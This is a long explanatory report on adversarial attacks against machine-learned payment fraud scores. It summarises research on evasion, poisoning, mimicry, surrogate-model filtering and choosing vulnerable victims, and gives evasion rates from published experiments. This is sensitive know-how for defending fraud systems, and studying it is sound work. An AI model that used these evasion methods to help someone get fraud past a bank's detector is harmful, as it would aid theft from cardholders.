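# How fraudsters manipulate the scores of learned fraud detectors, and how defenders can resist

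## What is a fraud score, and what does it mean to manipulate one?

A fraud score is a number that a trained model gives to a payment or an account, with higher numbers meaning that fraud is more likely. Banks, card issuers and online platforms use these scores because they handle far too many payments for people to inspect. They let payments with low scores through, block those with the highest, and send some of the rest to human investigators. A thief with stolen card details gets the goods only if the score is low, so the thief has a reason to manipulate it, which means getting the model to score fraud as legitimate.

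### One payment, from checkout to label

Suppose somebody uses stolen card details to order a £240 phone online at two in the morning. The card issuer receives a record of the order with the amount, time, currency, type of merchant, device and so on. These fields are the raw features. On their own they are weak evidence of fraud, since plenty of honest people buy phones at night.

The only thing that might give the thief away is a mismatch with the cardholder's habits. The issuer's system therefore also computes aggregated features from the card's past transactions, such as the total spent in the same country over the last 24 hours. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how much these features help, using more than 30 million real card payments. They used PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks fraud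 above honest payments, with 1 being perfect. Adding 13 aggregated features to the raw ones raised one standard model's PR-AUC from 0.163 to 0.219. Production systems may use many more. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a scorer at a European retail bank with 87 features, including counts and sums of a card's payments over one hour, 24 hours and seven days.

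The model turns all this into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a set of hand-written rules then determines what happens to the transaction. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works at Feedzai, which runs fraud detection for merchants and banks. Each rule has a condition and an action: accept, alert or decline. The condition may refer to the score, to other features, or to a blacklist of known bad cards and email addresses. If several rules fire, the one with the highest priority applies, so an order placed from a blacklisted email address can be declined even if its score is low. Rules also become outdated. When Aparício and colleagues searched for smaller rule sets for two Feedzai clients, they matched the original performance with about half of the rules for one client and about a fifth for the other.

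The simplest version of the final decision uses two thresholds, as in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026). The institution approves transactions that score below the lower threshold, declines those at or above the upper one, and reviews the rest. Each institution sets its own thresholds, but the number of investigators limits how far apart they can be. The share of transactions that investigators can review, often about 1%, is called the alert budget. Some designs add another layer. For example, *SR-Fraud* (2026) screens transactions quickly with a conventional model and rules, then passes only the high-risk or ambiguous cases to an agent built on a large language model.

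Fraud detection has two stages because there is little time to check a payment before it goes through. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the system has about a hundred milliseconds while the payment is in progress, so the first stage usually relies on simple rules and raw features, and it errs on the side of letting payments through. A slower second stage examines completed payments using aggregated features, and investigators check its alerts. The phone order might well succeed, and the issuer might then block the card two days later.

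The last step is the label, the record of whether the payment was fraud. Labels come from investigators' verdicts and from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and asks for the money back. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating these investigations, the findings usually return to the system as new rules or training data. This feedback is slow; in the real system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, investigators had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days, and some cardholders reported fraud only weeks afterwards. Until someone reports it, a missed fraud looks the same as an honest purchase in the bank's data.

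### How a model produces the number

Most fraud scores come from two families of models. The first is built from decision trees. A tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the amount is above £200 or whether the card has made more than three payments in the last hour. The answers lead to an estimate of how likely fraud is. A random forest trains many trees on different random samples of the data and averages their estimates. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the outputs. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud models, describes gradient-boosted trees as a common production choice.

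A neural network multiplies the features by learned weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers to produce a single number between 0 and 1. Some networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), process a card's recent payments in order, which lets them build their own summary of the card's history and rely less on hand-made aggregates.

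A neural network's score generally changes gradually as an input changes, so an attacker who has the model can calculate which small change would lower the score fastest. A tree's score stays flat and then jumps when an input crosses one of the cut-off values, so there is no slope to follow. Attackers can still manipulate a tree's score, but they need other methods. Zeng and colleagues test their tree models mainly with attacks that use only the model's outputs.

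### Why accuracy hides the damage

Four counts describe how well a system does at a given threshold. True positives (TP) are frauds that raise an alert, false positives (FP) are honest payments that raise one, false negatives (FN) are missed frauds, and true negatives (TN) are honest payments that go through.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all frauds that raise an alert.
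- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all payments, the share that the system sorts correctly.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 transactions, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its investigators can handle 10,000 alerts, which normally include 1,600 of the frauds. Fraudsters then learn to hide half of the frauds the bank used to catch, while the bank still investigates 10,000 alerts.

| | Before manipulation | After manipulation | No detector at all |
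|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Honest payments alerted | 8,400 | 9,200 | 0 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Precision | 16% | 8% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 99.12% | 98.96% | 99.80% |

Missed frauds triple, but accuracy falls by only 0.16 of a percentage point. The bank with no detector even has the highest accuracy in the table. Because the 998,000 honest payments dominate the calculation, accuracy mostly measures how rarely the bank flags honest payments.

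These figures assume that the bank uses its full alert budget, which is natural because a bank that pays investigators will tend to lower the threshold until they have enough to do. The 800 alerts that the hidden frauds would have triggered then go to honest customers. If the bank left the threshold alone, alerts would drop to 9,200 and precision would be about 8.7%, with recall still at 40%.

The bank would not see that 40% straight away either, because measuring recall requires a count of the missed frauds, which comes with the chargebacks. The first sign would be investigators finding fraud in 8 of every 100 alerts instead of 16, but a real fall in fraud would look much the same for the first week or so.

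The example overstates how common fraud is. In 2024, about 0.015% of payments made with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or 150 in a million, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. The fraud rate is higher for online payments, because most card payments happen in person and most card fraud doesn't. A bank that alerted on 1% of all these card payments would have a precision of at most 1.5%, even if it caught every fraud. The European bank in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* handles 4.2 million transactions a day, with a fraud rate of 0.08%. Its model has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.83 on test data. If those rates held in live traffic, the model would flag roughly 3,900 payments a day, or about one in a thousand.

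Research data tend to contain more fraud than this. Fraud makes up 0.17%, 0.6% and 3.5% of the three public fraud datasets that Zeng and colleagues use. Precision depends heavily on that share, so a precision figure from an experiment is a poor guide to a live system unless it is adjusted for the difference.

Precision and recall also depend on the threshold, so researchers often use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, to compare models without choosing one. To draw the curve, they start with a threshold so high that only the top-scoring payment raises an alert, then lower it step by step and plot precision against recall at each step. The area under the curve is 1 if every fraud scores above every honest payment. For a model that ranks at random, it is close to the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.002 in the worked example. A value such as the 0.219 that Nguyen and colleagues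 report can therefore be much better than it looks. However, PR-AUC includes thresholds that no bank could use in practice, and it counts a £5 fraud the same as a £5,000 one. Recall at the alert budget is a closer measure of what matters to a bank with a fixed team of investigators.

### Evasion and poisoning

To show where an attacker can intervene, let z be the raw features of a payment, h the card's history, g the step that computes aggregated features, and f the trained model. The score is f(z, g(z, h)), and the payment raises an alert if the score reaches the threshold t.

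In evasion, the fraudster leaves f unchanged and chooses a different z, so that the score falls below t and the payment still makes money. The phone thief might place a smaller order at a more ordinary hour. Each payment also becomes part of h for later payments, so a series of payments can shift the aggregated features too. How far the fraudster can shift the score depends on what they know and control. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that much of the theory of such attacks was developed for image recognition, where the data put few constraints on the attacker. Payments are much more constrained, because an amount can't be negative and the aggregated features depend on the card's earlier payments.

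Poisoning changes f. The attacker gets misleading examples into the training data, so that the next version of the model gives some kinds of fraud a low score. Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the more serious danger in payments, because outsiders generally can't reach a bank's training data. A production system also processes so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to add enough of their own to matter. But Lunghi and colleagues add that a model that retrains often may rely heavily on the most recent data, and then fewer examples might be enough.

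Evading the model can also corrupt its training data. If a fraud gets past the model and nobody reports it, it is recorded as an honest payment, whether or not the fraudster planned that. Attackers can also raise the scores of honest payments to cause false alarms and disrupt the service. Lunghi and colleagues count this as an attack on the system's availability.

### What else makes fraud scores fail

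Models also get worse even when nobody attacks them, because of concept drift, which is change over time in how genuine customers or fraudsters behave. If people take up a new way of paying or start shopping abroad, a model trained on last year's habits misjudges them. In the notation above, f stays the same while the whole population of payments changes.

Drift and evasion have different causes, but the bank sees only the effect. Evasion is also one source of drift, and Aparício and colleagues describe drift in fraud detection as often adversarial. British card fraud shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association of the country's banks, gives the average loss per case of card fraud as £410 in 2015 and £158 in 2025, while the number of cases hit a record. A shift from a few large frauds to many small ones is what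 one would expect if criminals were trying to keep their scores down, though UK Finance credits stronger customer authentication, such as one-time passcodes, with reducing the average loss. Both explanations may be right, and the totals alone can't settle the question.

In a scam, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The industry calls this authorised fraud, or authorised push payment (APP) fraud, to distinguish it from unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes the payment without the account holder's permission. The device, location and passcode in a scam are genuine because the real customer is making the payment. The model may therefore give the payment a low score even if the criminal manipulated only the customer and never thought about the model.

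The boundary between deliberate evasion and other fraud isn't always clear. UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes later, larger ones harder to detect. The small payments affect the aggregated features just as deliberate evasion would, even if the scammer only wanted to win the victim's trust.

### How much money is at stake

The usual worldwide figure for fraud losses covers only cards. The Nilson Report (2025), a newsletter on the card industry, put these losses at $33.41 billion in 2024, down 1.2% from $33.83 billion in 2023. That was 6.4 cents per $100 spent, according to the Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026), down from 6.6 cents the year before.

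European figures, which include bank transfers, show fraud rising. The EBA and ECB count €4.2 billion of payment fraud in the EEA in 2024, 17% more than the year before. Credit transfers account for €2.5 billion and cards for €1.3 billion. Manipulation of the payer, the category that covers scams, makes up more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value.

In the United Kingdom, UK Finance reports fraud losses of £1.28 billion in 2025, of which £703.4 million was unauthorised and £576.4 million authorised. In the first half of 2026, unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million and authorised losses rose by 22% to £316 million, according to the association's latest figures, reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Scams, which cause the authorised losses, made up 48% of the total, compared with 35% in 2020.

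British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted. The published statistics sort the fraud that got through by payment type and by who authorised the payment, but they don't record why the controls missed it. They therefore give only a rough upper limit on the losses from manipulated scores.

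## What can a fraudster change, see and afford?

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In payment fraud, the attacker wants to make money by getting a payment to score below the threshold. Papers differ much more on what the attacker knows and can do, and those assumptions largely determine how dangerous an attack looks. Someone with a copy of the bank's model and the cardholder's statements can do far more than someone who has only bought a card number.

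### What the fraudster can change

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the features of a card payment into three groups, written x = (x_c, x_k, x_u):

- Controllable features (x_c) are the ones the fraudster chooses, such as the amount.
- Known features (x_k) are the ones the fraudster can see but not change, such as the card number.
- Unknown features (x_u) depend on things the fraudster can't see, such as the card's earlier payments.

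The fraudster looks at x_k and picks x_c. The issuer's system then adds x_u and checks the complete payment, which goes through only if both the hand-written rules and the trained model accept it.

A fraudster can usually control only a few features. For purchases on an e-commerce platform, *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) lists only the amount, the type of item and the time as controllable. Other systems also have fields that a fraudster can't change. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), a study from Sony, gives the example of a loan applicant, who can't edit the total they have borrowed in the past.

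A fraudster can change a feature without knowing its value. Suppose the thief is buying the £240 phone from the previous section, and the issuer's model uses the total spent on the card in the last 24 hours, including the current payment. If the cardholder has already spent S pounds, this feature equals S + 240. The thief can lower it by ordering a cheaper phone, but can't calculate the total without knowing S. The same is true of features that compare a payment with the card's average payment. A £60 order is ordinary for a card that averages £50 but unusually large for one used only to buy coffee.

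Some features that fraudsters don't know about have nothing to do with the card. For example, a model may use the number of recent frauds at the merchant's payment terminal. Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2023 that customers and fraudsters generally don't know this number.

Aggregated features also cause a problem for attack algorithms designed for images. These algorithms take the model's full list of features and return an altered list. A fraudster can submit only raw payments, so they must find payments that produce the altered list once the bank has combined them with the card's history. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, point out that often no such payments exist, because the features depend on one another. For example, an algorithm might return a 24-hour total of £300 and a seven-day total of £200.

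### What the fraudster knows

Carminati and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge with five items, and define four kinds of attacker by which items each one has.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box with data | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | No | Yes | No, but has an old leaked dataset or another bank's |
| Features and how the bank computes them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
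| Learning algorithm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trained parameters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Victim's past payments | Yes | One month | Yes | One month |

Their white-box attacker might be an intern who has collected everything at the bank. They call this a strong assumption and include it as a worst case. In the black-box column, even the attacker who knows nothing about the detector has a month of the victim's payments, about 18 on average. The attacker needs these to estimate the aggregated features, and could get them by infecting the victim's phone or computer with malware or by tricking the victim into giving up their bank login details.

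*FRAUD-RLA* rejects that assumption for ordinary card fraud, because stealing or cloning a card is much easier than infecting its owner's device and watching what they buy. It assumes an attacker who may know the detector's general design, including how it computes features, but not its trained parameters or the card's history. This departs from the usual computer security principle of assuming that every secret will leak. Lunghi and colleagues accept that a skilled attacker could obtain almost any piece of information, but doubt that anyone could do so often enough to threaten the whole system.

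I'd separate access to payment histories from access to the model, though the scale argument treats them alike. A fraudster has to collect payment histories victim by victim, whereas a model needs to leak only once.

A stolen copy of the model would help a fraudster with every card until the bank retrained it, so the argument applies more strongly to the victim's history than to the detector.

### What a test costs

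Someone attacking an image classifier can usually send it many trial pictures, see how it labels each one, and submit only the picture that works. A card fraudster can't test this way, because every trial is an attempted fraud on a real card, and the issuer may block the card afterwards. *FRAUD-RLA* describes this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because a payment used to learn about the detector can't also be used for the best method the fraudster already has.

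In a 2021 contest in the neighbouring field of phishing detection, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). A fraudster who lost a card with every query would lose 320 cards in making that many.

The detector's answers are also less informative than an image classifier's. An approved payment may still lead investigators to block the card a few days later, so approval is weak evidence that the payment was safe. Automatic checks limit how quickly anyone can make payments with one card, and the bank may retrain the model in the meantime. Lunghi and colleagues observed in 2023 that most of these problems would disappear for an attacker with unlimited cards, who could use each card once and finish before the model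 changed. They left open how many cards a realistic attack needs.

Public figures on the supply of stolen cards don't show how many working cards one gang can afford to lose. Mastercard (2026), citing research by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that the number of stolen card records for sale fell by almost 20% in 2025, but the number one gang can afford to lose could be large even in a shrinking market. Research on attacks rarely considers money. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three of the papers gave a cost in dollars.

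These limits can reverse the ranking of attacks. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested common attack algorithms under conditions specific to card fraud, and a naive attack that sampled payments at random beat all of them. A bank therefore learns little about its detector's safety from seeing standard image attacks fail.

### Does the payment have to look normal to a person?

Altering a picture of a panda to fool a classifier is only impressive if people still see a panda. Researchers call such a change imperceptible, and they disagree about whether a fraudster's changes must meet a similar requirement.

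Cartella and colleagues think it does, because fraud systems often send risky transactions to human investigators. They count a change as imperceptible if the fraud passes the whole check unnoticed, and they make their attack prefer changes that investigators are unlikely to examine. Each feature gets a weight, and changing a feature with a high weight counts as a larger alteration. If v is the feature's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1, the weights are:

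- α + βv for a feature that investigators check
- β(1 − v) for a feature that they ignore

The cheapest change is therefore to a feature that the model relies on and investigators ignore.

Lunghi and colleagues take the opposite view in *FRAUD-RLA*, writing that "imperceptibility should not be part of the attackers' goal". Investigators see only the few payments that the automatic system scores as most suspicious, so they never see a fraud that gets past it.

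The disagreement is mostly about how much a person reviews. With the two thresholds from the previous section, and ignoring the hand-written rules, the chance that a fraud succeeds is:

P(success) = P(score below the lower threshold) + P(score in the review band) × P(investigator approves it)

Looking normal helps only with the last factor. Investigators may see one card payment in a thousand, so a fraudster making card payments will usually do better by aiming below the lower threshold. But Cartella and colleagues report their main results on loan applications, and a lender may well have staff read most of those, in which case the second term can be larger.

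Their experiments don't show that appearance made a difference, however. They assumed that investigators would check 10 of the 20 fields on a loan application, but measured success by the model's decision. They also tested 44 altered frauds on a system in commercial use, which accepted 6, all without a human check. That result fits the view in *FRAUD-RLA* at least as well as their own.

For card payments, Lunghi and colleagues seem to be right about a single purchase. Their argument is weaker for a fraudster who wants to keep using the same card, because investigators may examine completed payments and block the card.

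Card fraudsters often have no original payment to preserve, so they can choose any amount and time that makes money. This makes them stronger than attackers who have to stay close to an original, as in image attacks. A test that allows only small changes to past frauds may therefore make a detector look safer than it is.

### Some accounts are easier targets

A fraudster with access to several accounts can also choose which one to use. Doytshman and colleagues tested how much that choice is worth, using 3.2 million purchases made on an e-commerce platform between 2010 and 2012. They inserted simulated frauds into customers' purchase histories and recorded how much money a detector would have missed. They then trained a second model to predict this loss from a customer's spending habits and called its output a fraudability score.

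In the simplest attack, the simulated fraudster picked the mutable features at random. The detector missed 24% of these frauds when the victims were also random. When the fraudster had observed 1,921 accounts and attacked the 100 with the highest predicted scores, the detector missed 38%, and the average amount stolen per victim rose from €215 to €574. With only 320 observed accounts, the highest miss rate was 32%. Choosing victims mattered less for frauds that the researchers had shaped to fool a surrogate model, because the detector already missed 93% of those with random victims and missed at most 99% with chosen ones.

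High scores correlated with the average size of a customer's purchases, the variation in their amounts, and the time between them. Doytshman and colleagues suggest that irregular spenders are harder to protect, which makes sense if the detector looks for departures from habit. But they defined the score by the amount stolen, so the correlations may partly arise because larger frauds are less conspicuous on accounts with larger purchases.

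They suggest platforms could require extra authentication for exposed customers or lower the threshold for them. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and irregular spenders probably already get a disproportionate number.

These percentages may not carry over to other systems, because all the frauds were simulated and the study kept only customers with at least 30 purchases, about 1% of the total. The 24% is still useful as a measure of how often plain guessing works. If the fraudster lost an account each time a fraud was detected, guessing would need about four accounts for every fraud that got through.

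### What real attackers do

Guessing may also be closer to what criminals do than the gradient-based methods used in much of the research on evasion. Gradients show how to change an input so that the score falls fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

They also obtained data on about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors, where real attackers have no access to the model's gradients.

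This evidence has gaps. Incident databases may miss successful evasions because nobody noticed them. The phishing sample contained pages that were difficult for the detector to classify, so it would have left out any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove the answer either way.

Data on card fraud suggest something similar. *FRAUD-RLA* cites earlier work in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first used a stolen card. After that, their earlier frauds on the card help predict later ones. Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) made such predictions using real payments from the payment company Worldline, then added artificial frauds based on them to a detector's training data. The results were competitive with standard ways of generating extra examples. Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025), which includes this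 work, concludes that fraudsters have limited knowledge of the cards they steal. None of this shows that fraudsters adapt to the fraud score, since a thief might repeat a purchase out of habit.

### What criminals do with AI

Reports from 2025 and 2026 contain many examples of criminals using AI, but most don't involve manipulating a fraud score. Anthropic's threat report on misuse of its Claude models (2025) lists a bot for romance scams, services for creating synthetic identities, and a tool that profiled victims from data stolen by malware. The romance bot deceives a person, who may then send the money from their own phone. Synthetic identities mainly threaten a bank's checks when someone opens an account. Victim profiling is more relevant, because it could give a fraudster some of the history that the threat model in *FRAUD-RLA* leaves out.

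Companies that sell protection also publish figures that are easy to misread. *Emerging Signs of AI-Agent Abuse* (Kaiserman, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the security company HUMAN measured a 6,900% increase in AI-agent traffic during 2025. That traffic includes agents that shop for honest customers, so we can infer little about fraud from the increase. According to Payments Dive, Visa says that criminals time their use of stolen data to avoid detection. This is plausible because time is a feature that fraudsters control, but stolen card details might also go unused for weeks because nobody has bought them yet.

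Card testing is better documented. Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* follows one stolen card that appeared on 28 September 2025 at a merchant that card-testing services are known to abuse, and again on 10 October. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* describes the support behind such testing as industrial in scale. Criminals learn from these tests whether a card still works, but not how a model would score a large purchase on it.

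Anthropic's report also covers an online store for stolen cards that its operator built with Claude. The operator's software switched between several card-validation services and added delays to disguise its activity, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association for security professionals. This was an attempt to get past anti-fraud checks. Anthropic could see what the operator was building, but an AI company can't normally see whether a card issuer's scores changed as a result.

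The clearest attempt to manipulate a score involves typing speed. Some anti-fraud systems check how a user enters text, because software can fill in a form much faster than a person. ThreatFabric's *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* describes malware that controls a victim's phone remotely and waits a random 0.3 to 3 seconds between text inputs. Other malware pauses to let a slow phone catch up, but that wouldn't require random delays, so ThreatFabric infers that the developer wanted to imitate a person. The code is good evidence of that aim, but it can't show how often the delays evade detection.

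Herodotus also weakens the argument that malware attacks take too much work to become widespread. The Record's *New Android malware mimics human typing to evade detection, steal money* reports that Herodotus is being used in active campaigns in Italy and Brazil, and that its developer has advertised plans to sell it as a service. Criminals could then rent it without knowing how to write malware. Control of the victim's phone could also give them the payment history in the banking app, which Carminati and colleagues assume their attacker has.

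## Can an attacker prepare low-scoring fraud without testing the real detector?

In simulations, attackers can prepare low-scoring fraud without testing the real detector. They can copy the habits of honest customers (mimicry), or train their own imitation of the bank's detector (a surrogate model) and submit only the payments it accepts. Both methods use data instead of trial payments, so the attacker doesn't lose a card with every test. How well they work depends mostly on how many features the attacker controls and how good the bank's detector is.

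### Imitating honest customers

Mimicry comes from research on intrusion detection, where attackers disguised malicious programs as ordinary ones. It suits payment fraud because almost all payments are honest, so an attacker with a random batch of payment records can treat it all as examples of honest behaviour without knowing which few were fraudulent.

*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) tested mimicry on data from a large Italian bank. It assumed a strong attacker who knows how the detector works and has watched the victim's payments through malware. This attacker tries to steal as much as possible while keeping each payment's risk score low and the account's total activity within its usual range. The detector still caught up to 80% of these frauds, with a false positive rate below 10%. That false positive rate may be too high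 in practice, because the bank's analysts could review only about 1–5% of transactions.

Lunghi and colleagues tested a simpler version in *FRAUD-RLA*, for an attacker who hasn't seen the victim's payments. The attacker fits a statistical distribution to some genuine payments and draws the controllable features from it. Against a random forest trained on simulated card data, the best variant succeeded 86% of the time when the attacker controlled every feature. Success fell to 26% when the attacker couldn't control the features based on the customer's and the terminal's history. The forest missed 18% of the ordinary frauds in its test data, so mimicry helped this more limited attacker very little. Neural networks did somewhat worse, with the attack succeeding 90% and 33% of the time in the same two cases.

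A sample of 1,000 records worked about as well for mimicry as the full training set, so a bank that keeps most of its data secret gets little protection if a small sample leaks.

### Building a copy of the detector

In a surrogate attack, the attacker trains their own model on payments labelled as fraudulent or honest, generates candidate frauds, and discards those the model flags. Lunghi and colleagues think few fraudsters could obtain the labelled data this requires.

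The filter is useful only if the bank's detector tends to accept what the surrogate accepts, a property researchers call transferability. Two models trained on similar payments usually learn similar patterns, even if one is a random forest and the other a neural network, because both are trained to separate the same kinds of fraud from the same kinds of legitimate payments. A payment that resembles the customer's usual ones should therefore get a low score from both. There is less reason to expect the models to agree on strange inputs, because neither was trained on anything like them.

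Let f be the detector and t its threshold, and let f̂ and t̂ be the surrogate and its threshold. The share of planned frauds x that get through is:

P(f̂(x) < t̂) × P(f(x) < t | f̂(x) < t̂)

The first factor is the injection rate, the share of planned frauds that the attacker submits. The second is the evasion rate, the share of submitted frauds that the detector misses. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) explains that inputs which barely fool the surrogate may rarely fool the real classifier. A cautious attacker therefore lowers t̂, which should raise the evasion rate but leaves fewer frauds to submit.

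*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) reports that attackers could evade neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, with high probability even when they trained their surrogate copy on a small dataset.

### Why gradient methods struggle with aggregated features

An attacker who has a surrogate could follow its gradient to a lower score, but the altered aggregates may not match any real payments.

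Suppose a card has made three payments today, including the fraud, for a total of £300. The detector uses the count (3), the total (£300) and the mean (£100). A gradient method might change these to 2.6, £270 and £80. Nobody can make 2.6 payments, and rounding the count to 3 still leaves an impossible combination, because three payments totalling £270 have a mean of £90, not £80.

The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. In Carminati and colleagues' 2020 bank-transfer experiments, the detectors used more than 20 features, but the attacker could freely vary only the amount and the time. The attacker could therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the feature combinations that a gradient method might return.

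Carminati and colleagues also tested attacks without this problem by assuming an insider could enter altered aggregates directly into the bank's system. Two gradient methods fooled the attacker's own neural network 99% and 98% of the time, but the same altered frauds fooled a random forest only 16% of the time, even though the forest was trained on the same data and features. A third method fooled the network 12% of the time and the forest 9%. The attacks may have transferred poorly because the methods had to change the features a lot, which probably made the altered frauds unlike anything in the training data.

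*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* suggests getting around the first problem by modifying the real object at each step and recomputing its features. In *AdvBench*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Biarese adapted gradient methods to produce real transactions and compared them with methods that use only the surrogate's output. In one set of black-box simulations against gradient-boosted trees, the gradient methods stole between €50,000 and €835,000, while the output-only methods stole between €749,000 and €2.3 million.

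The detector rarely caught frauds from the gradient methods, but these methods submitted few. Trees have no gradient, so the gradient methods needed a neural network as the surrogate. This network raised false alarms more than 13 times as often as the tree-based surrogate that the other methods used, so it probably discarded many frauds that the bank would have accepted. The gap between the gradient methods and the others narrowed when the attacker knew the bank's features, and the gradient methods did better than the others when the bank's own detector was a neural network.

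### A simulated attack on six bank detectors

In the main experiment by Carminati and colleagues, the simulated attacker proposes a real transaction, computes its aggregated features from the victim's history, and submits it only if the surrogate accepts it. This method does not use gradients.

The data came from one banking group. The older dataset has 548,833 transactions by 53,243 customers from 2012–13, and the newer has 470,801 transactions by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. The researchers had no labelled frauds, so they worked with bank staff to design synthetic ones and added enough to make up about 1% of the data. They trained six detectors on the newer data up to January and attacked them in February. They assumed the bank could review 1% of transactions, so each detector flagged the 1% with the highest scores.

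In the three scenarios, the attacker tried to make 20 payments of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000 from each victim's account. Each scenario had 1,600 planned frauds, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. The surrogate was a random forest in all but the white-box attacks. The black-box and grey-box attackers both trained it on the older dataset, but the grey-box attacker also knew the bank's features. The black-box attacker with data trained it on the newer dataset.

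The table gives each evasion rate as a range over the three scenarios. The first column of figures shows how many ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed in validation, before any attack.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Black-box | Black-box with data | Grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 57–59% | 52–65% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 87–89% | 85–93% |
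| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 6% | 80–87% | 76–83% | 73–93% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Hybrid retrained on analysts' feedback | 10% | 54–84% | 45–78% | 64–90% |
| System then in use at the bank | 89% | 75–95% | 75–94% | not tested |

The abstract gives a range of 60% to 100%, but several entries are lower. The hybrid detector missed 54% in one black-box scenario and 45% when the attacker had the bank's data.

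The first column shows that logistic regression, the simplest model here, already missed more than half of ordinary frauds. The bank's own system missed 89% of them, partly because the researchers kept the analysts' settings, which mainly targeted foreign transactions. Its evasion rates under attack therefore don't show that the surrogate helped. The evidence is much stronger for the random forest, which missed 4% of ordinary frauds but about 60% of the attacks, and for the neural network and XGBoost. The comparison is still rough because the ordinary frauds followed different patterns from the attacks.

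Carminati and colleagues conclude that knowing only the training data or only the features gives an attacker little advantage. Against the random forest, an attacker with the bank's current training data did slightly worse than one with data more than a year old. Knowing the features helped in some scenarios and hurt in others. However, even their black-box attacker had a month of each victim's payments and data from the target bank, which may have been most of what an attacker needed.

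White-box attackers evaded every detector 100% of the time, almost by definition, because their surrogate is the detector itself and they submit only what it accepts. The injection rate, the share of planned frauds they submitted, is more informative. It was 31–39% for the random forest and 97–99% for logistic regression, so even an attacker with a perfect copy of the forest had to give up about two-thirds of the planned frauds.

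In the first scenario, black-box attackers submitted 58.5% of their planned frauds and the random forest missed 63% of those, so about 37% of the planned frauds got through, compared with 39% for white-box attackers, who had a perfect copy of the detector. Having the perfect copy mostly helped attackers avoid submitting frauds that the bank would catch, and hardly increased the number that succeeded. Against the neural network, it helped them avoid getting caught and also raised the share that got through from about 50% to 68%.

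A bank can block an account after catching a single fraud, so the share of victims with at least one detected fraud also matters. For black-box attacks on the random forest, this share was 93%, 84% and 68% in the three scenarios. For the neural network, it was between 22% and 44%. Carminati and colleagues consider the attack very risky against a random forest, where a criminal would have at best about a one-in-three chance of avoiding detection on every fraud against a given victim.

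The attacker's chance of getting every payment against a victim past the forest is better than the evasion rate suggests. In the third scenario, the attacker submitted about 3.5 payments per victim, and the forest missed 62% of them. If the outcomes were independent, the forest would have caught at least one fraud for about 81% of victims, but in the experiment it did so for only 68%. Successful frauds therefore seem to cluster on certain accounts, perhaps because some customers are easier to imitate or because the surrogate allowed fewer payments on some accounts.

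### Thresholds and fixed fields

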